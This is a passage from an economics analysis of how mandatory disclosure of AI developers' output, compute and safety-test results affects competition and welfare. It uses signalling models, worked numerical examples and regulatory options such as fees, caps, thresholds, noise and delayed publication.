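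The signalling distortion is A's overproduction in period 1. Whether it reduces welfare depends on harm to third parties. Suppose the harm from A's output in period 1 equals half the square of that output. Buyers' benefit is the same amount, so the two cancel and welfare in period 1 equals A's profit. The outputs A would choose in private, 41 if it is low-cost and 35 if it is high-cost, therefore also maximize welfare in that period. A low-cost A reduces welfare by 16 by producing 45 instead. A high-cost A does not change its output, so the average loss is 8.

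With this level of harm, publication raises welfare by 8.5 in period 2 and lowers it by 8 in period 1. The net gain of 0.5 is negligible compared with A's average earnings of more than 2,200.

If output causes no harm, the overproduction raises welfare. As a low-cost A raises its output from 41 to 45, the price falls from 59 to 55, so buyers value the extra units at 57 each on average. Each unit costs 18 to produce and so adds an average of 39 to welfare. The four together add 156, because buyers gain 172 and A loses 16. A monopolist usually produces too little, and A makes up part of that shortfall by producing more to impress B. The extra units reduce welfare only if they cause more than 39 of harm each on average. If total harm is half the square of output, they cause an average of 43 each, so welfare falls.

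| Harm from A's output in period 1 | Welfare effect of the signalling distortion (average) | Total effect of publication |
|---|---|---|
| None | +78 | +86.5 |
| One quarter of output squared | +35 | +43.5 |
| Half of output squared | −8 | +0.5 |
| Output squared | −94 | −85.5 |

It is hard to say which row AI belongs in, because the harm from an AI model depends on what people do with it as well as on how much output it produces. A million words of customer service and a million words of help with a cyberattack count as the same quantity here. If most of the extra use is harmless, publication probably does more good than harm, at least through this mechanism.

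### What the results depend on

The slight net gain of 0.5 depends heavily on the two costs chosen. Suppose A's possible costs are 28 and 30. In private, a low-cost A would produce 36 units. Passing as low-cost is worth about 16 to a high-cost A, so a low-cost A must produce 39 to be believed. The gap between the costs is one-sixth of what it was, but overproduction falls only from four units to three. When the two types are so alike, a high-cost A can easily copy a low-cost A, so the low-cost A has to produce well above its normal output to distinguish itself.

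The information effect, by contrast, almost disappears, because B gains little from learning which of two similar costs is true. If harm equals half the square of output, the information from publication now raises welfare by about 0.2, while the distortion lowers it by about 4.5. Spector also finds that distortion matters more than information when costs are close together. In his model, buyers benefit because they get more output, and that output harms nobody else.

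Adding a third possible cost also makes the distortion worse. Suppose A's cost is equally likely to be 18, 24 or 30. A middle-cost firm must now distinguish itself from a high-cost firm, so it produces 42 units instead of the 38 it would produce in private. A low-cost firm must then produce about 46.5 units to keep a middle-cost firm from copying it. At the same level of harm, the average loss from distortion rises from 8 to 15.6 and the gain from information falls from 8.5 to 5.7, so publication now lowers welfare by about 10. Real firms could have any cost within a range, so an example with only two costs probably understates the distortion.

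The distortion can disappear if the possible costs are very far apart. A high-cost firm then wouldn't try to pass as low-cost, because matching even the low-cost firm's usual output would mean producing too much to be worthwhile. In Spector's model, when the two costs are equally likely, the distortion disappears once the gap between them reaches 40% of the difference between the highest price any buyer would pay and the high cost. With a top price of 100 and a high cost of 30, the gap would have to be at least 28. In the worked example, where A has the first market to itself, the gap would have to reach 36, which is impossible because the low cost would be negative.

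The example also assumes that B learns A's output only from the publication. In reality, B could also infer it from A's price. If B knew exactly how demand depended on price, it could work out from a price of 59 that A had sold 41 units, and a disclosure law would add nothing. Spector rules this out by assuming that demand varies so unpredictably that firms can infer nothing from the price. AI developers post prices for the use of their models, but a rival would also need to know how much customers buy at those prices. Rivals probably learn most from a disclosure law in a new market, where nobody yet has a good estimate of demand.

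B's cost is public in the example, so B has no reason to signal. When both firms have private costs, as in Spector's model, each has a reason to overproduce if its cost is low. A high-cost firm then produces slightly less than it would without publication, because its rival may be overproducing. Having more rivals does not necessarily weaken the incentive to signal. Sweeting and colleagues find that in some quantity-setting models, signalling lowers prices by a larger percentage with seven firms than with two.

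The example includes harm only in period 1. If output in period 2 did the same kind of harm, steadier total output would reduce the average harm by 2.5. This would exactly offset the buyers' loss and raise the information effect from 8.5 to 11.

### When firms meet again and again

In the worked example, A has to prove its cost only once, because after period 1 B knows the cost and neither firm has a reason to pretend. Mester points out that signalling continues if costs change over time. This year's output may reveal this year's cost exactly and still leave rivals unsure about next year's, so a firm has to prove its cost again. AI developers replace their chips and redesign their models often enough that an old estimate of their costs soon becomes much less useful.

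Firms may also signal without any disclosure law. In *Dynamic Oligopoly with Incomplete Information*, Bonatti, Cisternas and Toikka (2015) study firms that each know only their own costs and see only the market price, which also moves for reasons they can't observe. Each firm's output affects the price a little, so each can influence what the others believe about its costs. According to Sweeting and colleagues' summary, firms overproduce at first, but by less over time. Bonatti and colleagues find that, given long enough, firms end up producing what they would have if everyone had known all the costs from the start.

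This makes the worked example a poor guide to the size of a law's effect in a market where prices are informative. The example compares publication with complete ignorance, but rivals in such a market would already be learning from prices, and firms would already be distorting their output to influence them. A law requiring each firm to publish its output would speed up the learning. It would also reveal more when a firm has more than one competitor, because a firm that sees only the price learns just its competitors' average cost, while the published figures could show which of them has low costs.

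Repeated distortion can also prevent rivals from ever learning a firm's true costs. Sweeting and colleagues describe a newly merged company that knows how much the merger has cut its costs, while its rivals don't. If the savings are small, the company may indefinitely copy the output of a company with large savings.

Suppose that A and B from the worked example repeat period 2 every year, with no end date, and that B can see A's output. A high-cost A could produce 32 units each year, as a low-cost A would. B's best response is 18 units, and A earns 640 a year. If A instead produced 26 units, its best reply to B's 18, it would earn 676 that year, but B would realize that A's cost was high, and A would earn 576 in every later year. Copying the low-cost output therefore gives up 36 this year to earn 64 more in every later year. This is profitable as long as A values a dollar of next year's profit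 at 36 cents or more today, as almost any solvent company would.

B learns nothing about A's cost in this case, so there is no information effect. Buyers benefit because they get 50 units a year instead of 46. Sweeting and colleagues note that the condition resembles the one for collusion, since in both cases a firm gives up profit now to avoid a reaction later. Here, though, only one firm gives up profit, and it does so by selling more.

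Toxvaerd's *Dynamic Limit Pricing* (2016) extends the monopoly problem to many periods and finds that firms may hide their costs for a while and reveal them later. It also finds that limit pricing gets harder to sustain as the horizon lengthens or firms become more patient. In his model, a monopolist uses its price to influence whether a newcomer enters, whereas the company that Sweeting and colleagues describe already faces rivals and tries to limit how much they produce. The leading AI developers already compete with one another, so their situation is closer to the one Sweeting and colleagues describe, but a developer alone in a specialized market may be closer to Toxvaerd's monopolist.

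## Theory: when the effect weakens, reverses or helps firms collude

In the cost-signalling example, developer A overproduces to look low-cost. If A instead has private information about demand, it has an incentive to underproduce, because B builds less when it thinks the market is weak.

### When the secret is demand

Matsuno analyzes a law that forces a market leader to publish information. As in Gal-Or's 1987 model, the leader knows demand and chooses its output before the follower does. When the leader produces more, the follower has a reason to produce less, because less of the market is left, but also a reason to produce more, because the leader's higher output suggests that demand is strong.

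The two firms' products are similar but not identical. Matsuno measures the similarity with a number t between 0 and 1. An extra unit of one firm's output lowers the other firm's price by t times as much as it lowers its own. In equilibrium, the follower produces (2 − t) / (2 × (1 − t)) times as much as the leader, which is 1.5 times when t is 0.5 and three times when t is 0.8.

The table applies the model to a market where t is 0.5 and the first unit would sell for 140 more than it costs to make.

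| What the firms know and do | Leader produces | Follower produces | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know demand and choose at the same time | 56 | 56 | 3,136 | 3,136 |
| Both know demand and the leader chooses first | 60 | 55 | 3,150 | 3,025 |
| Only the leader knows demand, and it must publish its output | 40 | 60 | 2,800 | 3,600 |

The leader has to produce a third less than it would if both firms knew demand, even though the follower works out the true demand. If the leader produced more, the follower would take this as a sign of an even better market. In Matsuno's model, this leaves the leader worse off than the follower, no matter how similar the products are.

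Buyers lose too, because the two firms together produce 100 units instead of 115. Matsuno also simulates a rule that lets the leader keep its plan secret. Under that rule, buyers and the economy as a whole do better than under the mandate, although the firms' combined profits are lower. These totals leave out harm to third parties, so a mandate that makes a developer produce less could still be worthwhile if its output is dangerous enough.

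An AI developer probably knows more than its rivals about both its costs and its customers. In the cost-signalling example, B produces a third of a unit more for each unit increase in its estimate of demand or of A's cost. Suppose A publishes an output 2 units higher than B expected. Demand may be 4 higher than B thought, in which case B should produce 1⅓ more units, or A's cost may be 4 lower, in which case B should produce 1⅓ fewer. If B was equally unsure about both, it attributes half of the surprise to each and leaves its output unchanged. A then has no reason to distort its own output. The incentive to signal therefore depends on rivals being more uncertain about either demand or A's cost than about the other.

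### Competing on quantity or on price

The information effect also changes when A's secret is about demand instead of cost. In this version of period 2 of the cost-signalling example, A's cost is 24 for certain, and demand is either 94 or 106 with equal odds. The table compares what each side gains when B learns A's secret, leaving out any distortion.

| Average change when B learns the secret | The secret is A's cost | The secret is demand |
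|---|---|---|
| A's profit | +7 | −5 |
| B's profit | +4 | +4 |
| Buyers' benefit | −2.5 | +3.5 |
| Total | +8.5 | +2.5 |

Arya and Mittendorf explain the difference in *The interaction between corporate tax structure and disclosure policy*. Rivals that know a firm's costs produce less when those costs are low, as in the earlier example. Rivals that know demand is strong produce more, so the firm loses the chance to have a good market to itself. The gain from publishing costs grows with the number of rivals. By their formulas, A would gain 16 instead of 7 if it faced four firms like B.

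Economists proved general versions of these results in the 1980s by asking whether firms would agree in advance to share what they know. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, shows that firms share nothing in equilibrium when they compete on quantity and are unsure about demand, however closely their private information is related. Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, finds the opposite for information about costs. Sharing raises profits and total welfare, and no group of firms could do better by leaving an industry-wide exchange, but buyers lose, as in the example.

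The results reverse when firms compete on price. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, finds that two price-setting firms share what they know about demand and hide their costs. If firm B knows that firm A's costs are low, it expects A to charge less and lowers its price too, so A loses customers to B when each customer is most profitable to A.

Raith (1996) built a general model that covers nearly all of this earlier work. *Information sharing in oligopoly*, by Currarini and Feri, reports Raith's finding that a firm always gains when rivals learn more about its profits. When rivals learn more about their own profits, the firm gains if their choices tend to move in the same direction as its own, as prices do, and loses if they move in opposite directions, as quantities do. The "always" in the first result seems too strong. In *On the robustness of concealing cost information in oligopoly*,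 Hornig and Stadler solved Raith's model again and found that price-setting firms with differentiated products do best to hide their costs, however many firms there are, which agrees with Gal-Or's result for two firms.

Publication is much worse for buyers when firms compete on price. If the firms can see each other's market shares, each raises its price to look high-cost, as in Mailath's model. Spector finds that buyers lose from these higher prices and lose again once the firms know each other's costs. Total welfare can still rise, because the signalling may shift production to the more efficient firm. But welfare falls if the firms' possible costs are close together.

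AI developers are more likely to compete on price once they have idle capacity, so a disclosure law passed during a shortage of computing power could start to hurt buyers when the shortage ends.

Under a law that binds every developer, each one sees its rivals' figures in return for disclosing its own. In the model that Currarini and Feri describe, quantity-setting firms gain by pooling what they know about demand if the similarity of their products, measured like Matsuno's t, is below 2 / (number of firms + 1). That threshold is two-thirds for two firms and one-third for five. Kirby (1988), in *Trade Associations as Information Exchange Mechanisms*, finds that pooling can also benefit firms when each extra unit costs much more to make than the last, and that pooling always benefits buyers. A developer short of chips may well face such steeply rising costs.

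### Compute is an input

The cases so far involve firms that publish their output. Compute is an input, and a developer with low costs may use more or less of it than one with high costs.

Suppose A is again alone in the market in period 1, when it publishes its compute, and B enters in period 2. A's cost per unit of output is either 24 or 30. If it is 24, A either has cheaper chips and pays 4.80 for a unit of compute instead of 6, or has more efficient methods and needs four units of compute per unit of output instead of five. B knows which of these advantages a low-cost A would have.

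| Type of developer | Cost per unit of output | Output and compute in private | Output and compute when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-cost | 30 | 35 and 175 | 35 and 175 |
| Low-cost, with cheap chips | 24 | 38 and 190 | 42 and 210 |
| Low-cost, with efficient methods | 24 | 38 and 152 | 35 and 140 |

If a high-cost A passed as low-cost, its later profit would rise from 576 to 625, a gain of 49. It would therefore move its output up to seven units away from 35 to match a low-cost developer's compute figure. A developer with cheap chips has to use at least 210 units of compute to prevent this, because a high-cost A would need to produce 42 units of output to match it. An efficient developer instead has to use no more than 140 units of compute, which a high-cost A could match only by cutting its output to 28. If the efficient developer used 152 units, a high-cost A could match it by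 producing about 30 units of output and would lose only 21 in profit.

The same law thus makes the developer with cheap chips produce four units too many and the efficient developer three too few. If output does no harm, the efficient developer's cut lowers welfare by 118.5, and buyers bear nearly all of that loss. If rivals can't tell whether a high figure reflects cheap chips or waste, they will react less to it, and developers will gain less by distorting it.

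Publishing output alongside compute would solve the efficient developer's problem. B could divide compute by output and see that A needs four units of compute for each unit of output, though B still wouldn't know what A pays for its chips. No high-cost A could match that ratio by changing its output, so an efficient A could go back to producing 38.

Test scores and training compute together show how much capability a developer gets from its compute. A developer can't look efficient just by training a smaller model, because its score would fall. But it could train the model on questions like those in the test, which would inflate the score and could mislead the public as well as rivals.

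### What firms do before they publish

The examples assume that A already knows its costs and its market. In practice, A has to pay to learn about them, and a duty to publish changes how much that information is worth to it.

Miwa (2016), in *Welfare Effects of Endogenous Information Acquisition and Disclosure in Duopoly Markets*, models two firms that research demand before choosing their quantities. A firm that must by law publish its findings does less research, because its rival will use them too. In Miwa's formulas, mandatory disclosure increases the share of uncertainty left unresolved by 25% when product similarity is 0.5, and by nearly 50% when the products are almost identical. Publication still helps by spreading what the firms do know, but in some cases the loss from poorer research is greater, so the mandate lowers welfare.

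Disclosure has the opposite effect on research into costs. According to Miwa, Ganuza and Jansen show that it gives firms more reason to study their own costs, although they start from the standard view that regulators should not let quantity-setting firms share cost information, because buyers lose. Arya and Mittendorf's formulas may explain this result. With one rival and identical products, each unit of variance that a firm resolves about its own cost adds 1/4 to its expected profit if it keeps the result private and 4/9 if it publishes it. For demand, publication lowers the gain from 1/4 to 1/9.

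Developers have to run tests to get evaluation results, so a disclosure rule can also affect how much they test. A result that shows only how good a developer's own model is resembles information about a firm's own costs, so mandatory publication may encourage more testing. A result that shows whether a new training method works would help every developer, so a company that had to publish it might prefer not to run the test. Lawmakers could limit this problem by specifying which tests developers must run, though they would have to keep the list up to date.

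A developer can also respond to a disclosure law by changing its prices. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer that licenses its model to a company building an application. A low fee encourages the company to adapt the model and gain experience with it, which makes the company less likely to switch to a rival later. If a law requires the developer to publish everything that would help others adapt its model, some of that material will also make a rival's model easier to adopt. In some cases the developer then stops trying to keep the company as a customer and raises its fee, and the company does less adaptation despite having more information.

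Xu and colleagues find that the mandate lowers welfare when this early loss outweighs the later benefit of easier switching. The problem can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to other models. Their result applies to documentation and tools that others can reuse, so it supports caution about broad openness rules but not about publishing a compute total.

### Help for a cartel

Published figures can also make it easier for firms to limit output together. Suppose two firms each have a cost of 24 per unit, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If they compete, each produces 32 units and earns 1,024 a year. If they agree to produce 24 each, the price rises from 56 to 72 and each earns 1,152. But a firm that secretly produces 36 while the other keeps to 24 earns 1,296.

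Cheating therefore brings in an extra 144 a year until the other firm finds out. If both then go back to competing for good, the firm that cheated earns 128 a year less than it would have under the agreement. If a law requires each firm's output to be published every year, cheating is worthwhile only for a firm that values a dollar of next year's profit at less than about 53 cents today. Most firms value it at more than that, so the agreement would hold. If nothing ever revealed the cheating, each firm would always do better to cheat.

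Published costs can help with an earlier step in collusion, dividing up the market. Firms with different costs will disagree about who should cut output, and each has a reason to misstate its costs to get a larger share. *On the social value of publicly disclosed information and environmental regulation* (Elnaboulsi, Daher and Sağlam, 2018) models polluting firms whose verified cost reports are public. The reports generally make the market more efficient and help the regulator set pollution taxes, but they may also make collusion easier, which would undermine the environmental policy.

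Disclosing training compute would do little to help AI developers collude, because it doesn't show how much each firm sells. The compute used to run models is a better guide to sales, so disclosing it would let each firm check whether the others were limiting sales.

Regulators should not treat a willingness to share cost data as strong evidence of a cartel. Shapiro found that firms competing on quantity earn more when they know each other's costs, even if they never agree on anything. Lower output is more suspicious, but a developer may also cut output to make demand look weak or its methods look efficient.

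### Thresholds, totals, noise and delay

The simplest way for a law to reveal less than the exact figure is to disclose only whether a firm reaches a threshold. The result depends heavily on where the threshold is. In the original example, where A's cost is 18 or 30, A would produce 41 or 35 units respectively if its output were private. With a threshold of 38, a low-cost A would already produce enough, and a high-cost A would produce three extra units to reach it, giving up 9 in profit to gain 49 later. B would learn nothing about A's cost, even though a high-cost A would have distorted its output. A threshold of 45 would give the same result as publishing the exact figure, and one of 60 would have no effect because neither type of firm would try to reach it.

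Disclosing only whether a firm passed a safety test can improve safety more than disclosing its exact score. Li's *Optimal Design of Climate Disclosure Policies* models firms that want investors to think their carbon emissions are low. In the model, full disclosure leads to lower emissions than no disclosure, but revealing only whether a firm has met a target reduces them further. A firm gets no credit for falling just short, so it has more reason to meet the target. Under some conditions, the best policy is to publish exact figures for firms that meet the target and reveal only that the others missed it.

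AI rules could treat dangerous capabilities in the same way, though rivals as well as investors would read the results. The drawback is that the public would get less detail about the models that fail, the ones it most needs to know about.

Publishing an industry total instead of each firm's figure protects firms only if there are enough of them. With two firms, as Spector notes, each can subtract its own output from the total to find its rival's. With five, each learns only the other four's combined output, which would make it harder to judge any one rival's costs or to identify a firm that was breaking a cartel agreement. But citizens couldn't tell which developer was taking the most risk, which defeats much of the purpose of a safety law.

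A regulator could instead add random error to each figure before publishing it. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (Liu and Rahimian, 2026) studies an online platform that collects suppliers' private demand forecasts, adds noise to them and shares the combined forecast with the suppliers that took part. Adding noise can get suppliers to join, at least when the platform has useful information of its own to add, but it also makes the forecast less accurate, so the platform should add only as much as it needs to get every supplier to take part. This argument for noise doesn't apply to a mandate, which can require firms to report.

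Noise could still help hide costs. In the example, a low-cost A produces only 17% more than a high-cost A without disclosure, so a random error of about 20% would make the two hard to tell apart and give A less reason to overproduce. The public often needs much less precision than that. The legal thresholds for training compute in the EU and California differ by a factor of ten, and a 20% error would rarely put a model on the wrong side of either. Safety results need more precision, because noise could hide a small rise in a dangerous capability.

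A gains nothing by distorting its first-period output if disclosure is delayed until B has chosen its own output for period 2. Delay also weakens cartels. If the two firms in the cartel example could see each other's output only every second year, a firm that cheated would profit for two years before the other responded. Each firm would then have to value next year's dollar at 73 cents or more for the agreement to hold, instead of 53 cents.

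It would make sense to delay publishing compute figures but release safety test results at once. A year-old compute figure would still help researchers and lawmakers follow the industry's growth, but people need to know about a dangerous model while they are still using it.

Regulators could also choose when to release firms' costs. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) model firms that compete on price over two periods. If the firms know that their costs will become public after they set their first prices, they have no reason to use those prices to signal their costs. Buyers gain, and the firms do more to learn their own costs.

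But removing the incentive to signal isn't always good for buyers. In *Reputation, Disclosure, and the Scope of Entry*, an established firm invests in cutting its costs partly to convince a possible rival that it can respond strongly to competition. An audit that revealed the firm's ability beforehand would remove that motive, so the firm would make less of the investment that lowers costs and expands output. In the model, such an audit is never the best policy. It is best to publish the firm's conduct either every time or not at all, depending on whether responding in one market makes it more expensive to respond in another. More frequent publication also makes a strong response less informative, because more weaker firms imitate it.

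Thresholds, noise and delay work only if developers don't publish the exact figures themselves. Arya and Mittendorf point out that governments can require disclosure more easily than they can forbid it. A low-cost developer could publish an audited compute figure the day it releases a model, and rivals might then treat other developers' failure to publish one like a redaction.

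## Theory: can the regulator offset the loss by changing safety stringency?

A regulator that has to publish the figures promptly and in full can still adjust the safety rule. In the cost-signalling example, publication makes a low-cost developer A produce 45 units in period 1 instead of 41. If harm equals half the square of output, this lowers welfare by 16 when A is low-cost, or by 8 on average. A stricter rule would make A produce less, which might offset this loss.

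At this level of harm, A would choose the best possible output at either cost if nobody could see that output. The regulator would then have no reason to restrict output, so every rule in the table serves only to correct for signalling.

| Rule in period 1 | Low-cost A produces | High-cost A produces | Average loss | Does B learn A's cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 35 | 8 | Yes |
| Fee of 4 per unit | 43 | 33 | 4 | Yes |
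| Charge of 64 on output of 41 or more | 41 | 35 | 0 | Yes |
| Tests costing 64 for output of 41 or more | 41 | 35 | 32, minus any safety benefit | Yes |
| Cap of 41 | 41 | 41 | 18 | No |

### A fee on each unit

A monopolist in this market cuts its output by half the per-unit fee. With a fee of 4, A would privately choose 39 units at the low cost and 33 at the high one. A high-cost A would still gain 100 in period 2 by passing as low-cost, so it would still be willing to produce up to ten units more than the 33 it prefers. A low-cost A therefore has to produce 43 units to distinguish itself.

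Each type's output is now two units below or above its best level, a loss of 2² = 4. The fee is a transfer from A to the government, so it does not count as a loss. No other single fee does better. A fee of 8 would bring a low-cost A down to 41, but it would also bring a high-cost A down to 31, and the average loss would be back at 8.

The fee removes more of the loss when the regulator has reason to think A is low-cost. The best fee is 8 times the probability that A is low-cost, and the share of the loss it removes equals that probability. If the probability is 90%, the best fee is 7.2 and removes 90% of the loss. If it is 10%, the best fee is 0.8 and removes only 10%.

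Publication raises the best fee by 4 at every level of harm. The next table shows how publication changes period 1 welfare when there is no fee and when the regulator sets the best fee both before and after publication. A negative fee is a subsidy.

| Harm from A's output in period 1 | Best fee if output is private | Best fee if output is public | Effect of publication with no fee | Effect of publication with the best fees |
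|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −76 | −72 | +78 | +4 |
| One quarter of output squared | −25⅓ | −21⅓ | +35 | 0 |
| Half of output squared | 0 | 4 | −8 | −4 |
| Output squared | 25⅓ | 29⅓ | −94 | −12 |

A well-chosen fee makes both the benefits and the harms of publication much smaller. Most of the large effects in the column without a fee arise because A's average output was wrong to begin with, which a fee can correct. The fee can't correct the gap between the two types, which publication widens from 6 units to 10. The wider gap helps if output does no harm, because the ideal gap is then 12 units, but it hurts if harm equals output squared, because the ideal gap is then only 4.

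B's better information in period 2 is worth another 8.5. With the best fees, publication therefore lowers total welfare only in the bottom row, by 3.5. The top two rows are unrealistic, since governments are unlikely to pay AI developers to sell more.

Safety rules rarely take the form of a fee, though. If a rule makes A spend 4 per unit on monitoring, A still produces 43 or 33 units, but the monitoring uses up resources worth 152 on average. The rule reduces the signalling loss by only 4, so it is worthwhile only if the monitoring also prevents harm worth at least 148.

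### A fixed charge

Suppose A instead pays a charge of 64 only if it produces at least 41 units. A high-cost A that copied an output of 41 would give up 36 in profit and pay the 64, which would cancel the 100 it would gain later, so it keeps its output at 35. A low-cost A pays the charge because convincing B is worth 124 to it. It no longer has to overproduce, because paying the charge now shows B that its costs are low.

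If the government keeps the money from the charge, the distortion disappears without any loss to society. But the charge reduces a low-cost A's earnings by 48, so the most efficient developers would have a reason to lobby against it.

A charge of exactly 64 also allows a worse outcome, in which both types produce just under 41 units and B learns nothing. A low-cost A would earn 2,642 in that outcome, 1 more than by paying the charge. A slightly lower charge prevents this. With a charge of 60, a low-cost A would earn about 2,645 by paying and producing 41.3 units, so it would choose that instead.

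AI laws already impose something like a fixed charge, because developers take on extra duties once their training compute passes a threshold. But developers meet those duties mostly by spending on staff, documents and tests, and the government receives little of that money. If A has to run tests that cost 64, society spends 64 to avoid a loss of 16. The tests are worthwhile only if they also bring a safety benefit of at least 48.

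Overproduction is a cheaper signal than testing here because it costs A only 16 if its unit cost is low and 100 if it is high, while a fixed expense costs A the same either way. Testing compares somewhat better if A's unit cost is high because it pays more for computing. Test costs might then be proportional to unit cost, so tests that cost A 64 at a unit cost of 30 would cost it about 38 at a unit cost of 18. That is still more than twice what the tests would save.

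### A cap on quantity

A cap of 41 prevents a low-cost A from producing the 45 units it needs to prove that its costs are low. As in the pooling equilibrium described earlier, a high-cost A then gains by also producing 41 units, so B learns nothing about A's costs from its output.

Other outcomes are possible if B interprets output differently, but the D1 test favours this one. A low-cost A always has more reason to move up towards the cap, so B would take any output closer to the cap as a sign of low cost. The average loss rises from 8 to 18, and B also loses its information, worth 8.5.

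A looser cap of 44 doesn't solve the problem, because a high-cost A copies the low-cost output about 23% of the time and the average loss is nearly 14. A tighter cap does better, but even the best cap that stops A from proving its costs, 38, leaves an average loss of 9. At this level of harm, the regulator should prefer no cap.

Caps look better in period 1 when output is more dangerous. If harm equals output squared, a cap of 25⅓ keeps both types close to their best outputs and leaves an average loss of 6 in that period, compared with 13.5 under the best fee. But the fee also lets B learn A's cost, and including that gain of 8.5 makes the two instruments almost equal.

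### When the fee lasts, or the rival can stay out

So far, the fee has applied only in period 1. If both developers also pay it in period 2, the later market is worth less to A, so A has less reason to influence B. With a fee of 30 in both periods, a high-cost A would gain 60 instead of 100 by passing as low-cost, and a low-cost A would overproduce by about 1.7 units instead of 4. A fee of 48 would stop signalling from distorting output, but a low-cost A would then produce only 17 units, so no regulator would choose it for this purpose. If a model is dangerous enough to justify a heavy fee anyway, though, signalling is probably a minor concern.

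Publication matters much more if it can keep B out of the market. Suppose B must spend 390 to enter. Before this expense, it earns 324 if A is low-cost and 484 if A is high-cost. If B thinks the two are equally likely, it expects to earn 400 and enters, so it stays out only if A's output persuades it that A is probably low-cost. A high-cost A would earn 649 more in period 2 if it could keep B out, so a low-cost A has to produce about 60 units to prove that its cost is low. If harm is half the square of output, the average loss is about 190. The best fee in period 1 is then nearly 20, and it again removes only half the loss.

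A lasting fee alone can also keep B out. If both firms pay more than about 7 per unit in period 2, B can't recover its 390 even against a high-cost A. A then has no reason to signal, but customers have only one supplier.

When A's cost is high, B's entry raises the combined benefit to buyers and firms by about 280 before subtracting B's own expense, but B spends 390. B enters anyway because much of its profit comes from customers it takes from A. A regulator that wants to avoid this duplicated spending might tolerate a strict rule that protects A, so a developer's support for such a rule is weak evidence that the rule is good for safety.

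### Different rules for different firms

A single fee can only halve the loss because A pays the same amount at either cost. *On the Social Value of Disclosed Information and Environmental Regulation* (Elnaboulsi, Daher and Sağlam, 2015) models a regulator that sets a separate emissions tax for each of two polluters because part of each firm's cost is public. The firms compete on quantity and choose their outputs after the regulator sets the taxes. Without the public cost information, the regulator would set one tax for both firms.

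The less efficient firm pays the higher tax, which shifts production to the other firm. Under the paper's formula, a firm whose known cost is 12 higher than its rival's pays 6 more in tax per unit of output if the government values a dollar of tax revenue at $1.50. The tax gap shrinks as the government values revenue more, and disappears at $2.

This could make signalling worse. A high-cost firm would have two reasons to look low-cost, because its rival would produce less and its own tax would be lower. If the lower tax saved a high-cost A 44 in period 2 of the worked example, passing as low-cost would be worth 144 to it instead of 100, and a low-cost A would have to produce 47 units to be credible. Elnaboulsi and colleagues recognize that firms may conceal or distort what they must reveal, but they leave this out of the model. Their result shows what the information is worth to a regulator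 when firms don't manipulate it.

*Environmental Taxation, Information Precision, and Information Sharing* (Elnaboulsi, Daher and Sağlam, 2020) models firms that differ in how accurately they know their own costs. More accurate private information raises welfare when environmental damage is severe, but can lower it when damage is mild, because poorly informed firms produce more and buyers benefit from the extra output. The regulator therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the damage to know whether better cost information would raise welfare.

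### When the regulator also reads the figures

Developers may try to influence the regulator as well as their competitors. Suppose the regulator imposes extra duties on A in period 2 if it concludes from the published output that A is low-cost, perhaps because it expects low-cost developers to grow quickly. The duties are a fixed burden and don't change how much A produces in period 2.

| Later burden on a developer that looks low-cost | Low-cost A produces in period 1 | High-cost A produces in period 1 |
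|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 35 |
| 64 to 160 | 41 | 35 |
| 224 | 41 | 31 |

A moderate burden can cancel the distortion, because looking low-cost gives A an advantage over B but also brings extra regulation. A heavy burden reverses the distortion. At a burden of 224, a low-cost A would gain 100 by passing as high-cost, so a high-cost A has to cut its output to 31 to distinguish itself.

Confidential reporting doesn't remove this incentive, because the regulator still sees the figure. It may even increase the distortion. If the regulator alone could see A's output, and B could not observe the extra duties, a burden of 224 would make a high-cost A produce just 26 units. When B can also see the output, A's incentive to look strong to B partly offsets its incentive to look weak to the regulator.

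In *Asymmetric information, signaling and environmental taxes in oligopoly*, Antelo and Loureiro (2009) model firms that can influence the beliefs of both their rivals and the regulator over two periods. Each firm privately knows whether its technology is clean or dirty. Under some conditions, every firm wants to look clean in the second period. Such firms might distort their conduct even if they had no competitors.

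The best correction can also be a lower tax. Antelo (2011), in *Output taxation by a revenue-raising government under signaling*, studies a government that wants revenue and doesn't know how efficient a firm is. A monopolist's signalling always distorts its output, and the government responds by setting a lower first-period tax than it would if it knew the firm's technology. In an oligopoly, signalling may cost nothing. In the worked example, the best fee would also be lower if A were producing too little.

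The threat of tighter rules can discourage firms from doing more than the law requires. *The informational value of environmental taxes* (Ambec and Coria, 2021) models a firm that pays a tax on its pollution and a regulator that sets a minimum standard for cutting pollution but doesn't control the tax. A firm that can cut pollution cheaply goes beyond the standard to save tax. This reveals its low cost, so the regulator tightens the standard. A firm that expects this may do only the minimum, which economists call the ratchet effect. In the model, the regulator does best to start with a looser standard, because more firms then reveal their costs and the regulator can set a better standard later.

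Ambec and Coria also examine Swedish rules on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. Local regulators updated their standards more often, and tightened them more, for firms that paid the national pollution tax than for exempt firms. This suggests that regulators use what they learn from firms' conduct, although taxed and exempt firms may differ in other ways.

A similar problem could arise with safety testing. A developer that voluntarily runs more tests than the law requires shows that it can afford them. If it expects the regulator to make those tests compulsory, it may run fewer of them or keep them secret. A regulator could reduce this incentive by promising not to raise the legal minimum for several years, but it would then be slow to respond to new dangers.

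Developers may instead want the regulator to think that complying is expensive. Harstad and Eskeland model this incentive in *Trading for the Future* (2010) for firms that trade pollution permits. The firms expect the government to give more permits in the future to those with high costs, so they make their costs look high by buying more permits than they need. This pushes the permit price above the real cost of cutting pollution, and the market no longer directs the cuts to the firms that can make them most cheaply.

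Trading can then do more harm than good. An earlier version of *Trading for the Future* finds that non-tradable permits work better than tradable ones when the firms are similar, when permits are very valuable and when the government redistributes them often. Similar firms gain little from trading but can easily imitate one another, as in the worked example when A's two possible costs were close together. If a government gave developers tradable permits for compute and reallocated them every year according to apparent need, developers would have a strong incentive to buy too many.

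Whether firms will share information about their costs with a regulator can also depend on the form of the rule. Antoniou and Tsakiris (2015), in *On the Informational Superiority of Quantities Over Prices*, consider a single firm that must decide whether to share this information before learning it. The firm agrees if the regulator limits the quantity of pollution, but refuses if the regulator taxes it. With a limit, the regulator usually allows more pollution when cutting it turns out to be expensive, which is when the firm most needs help. With a tax, giving the regulator better information lowers the firm's expected profit.

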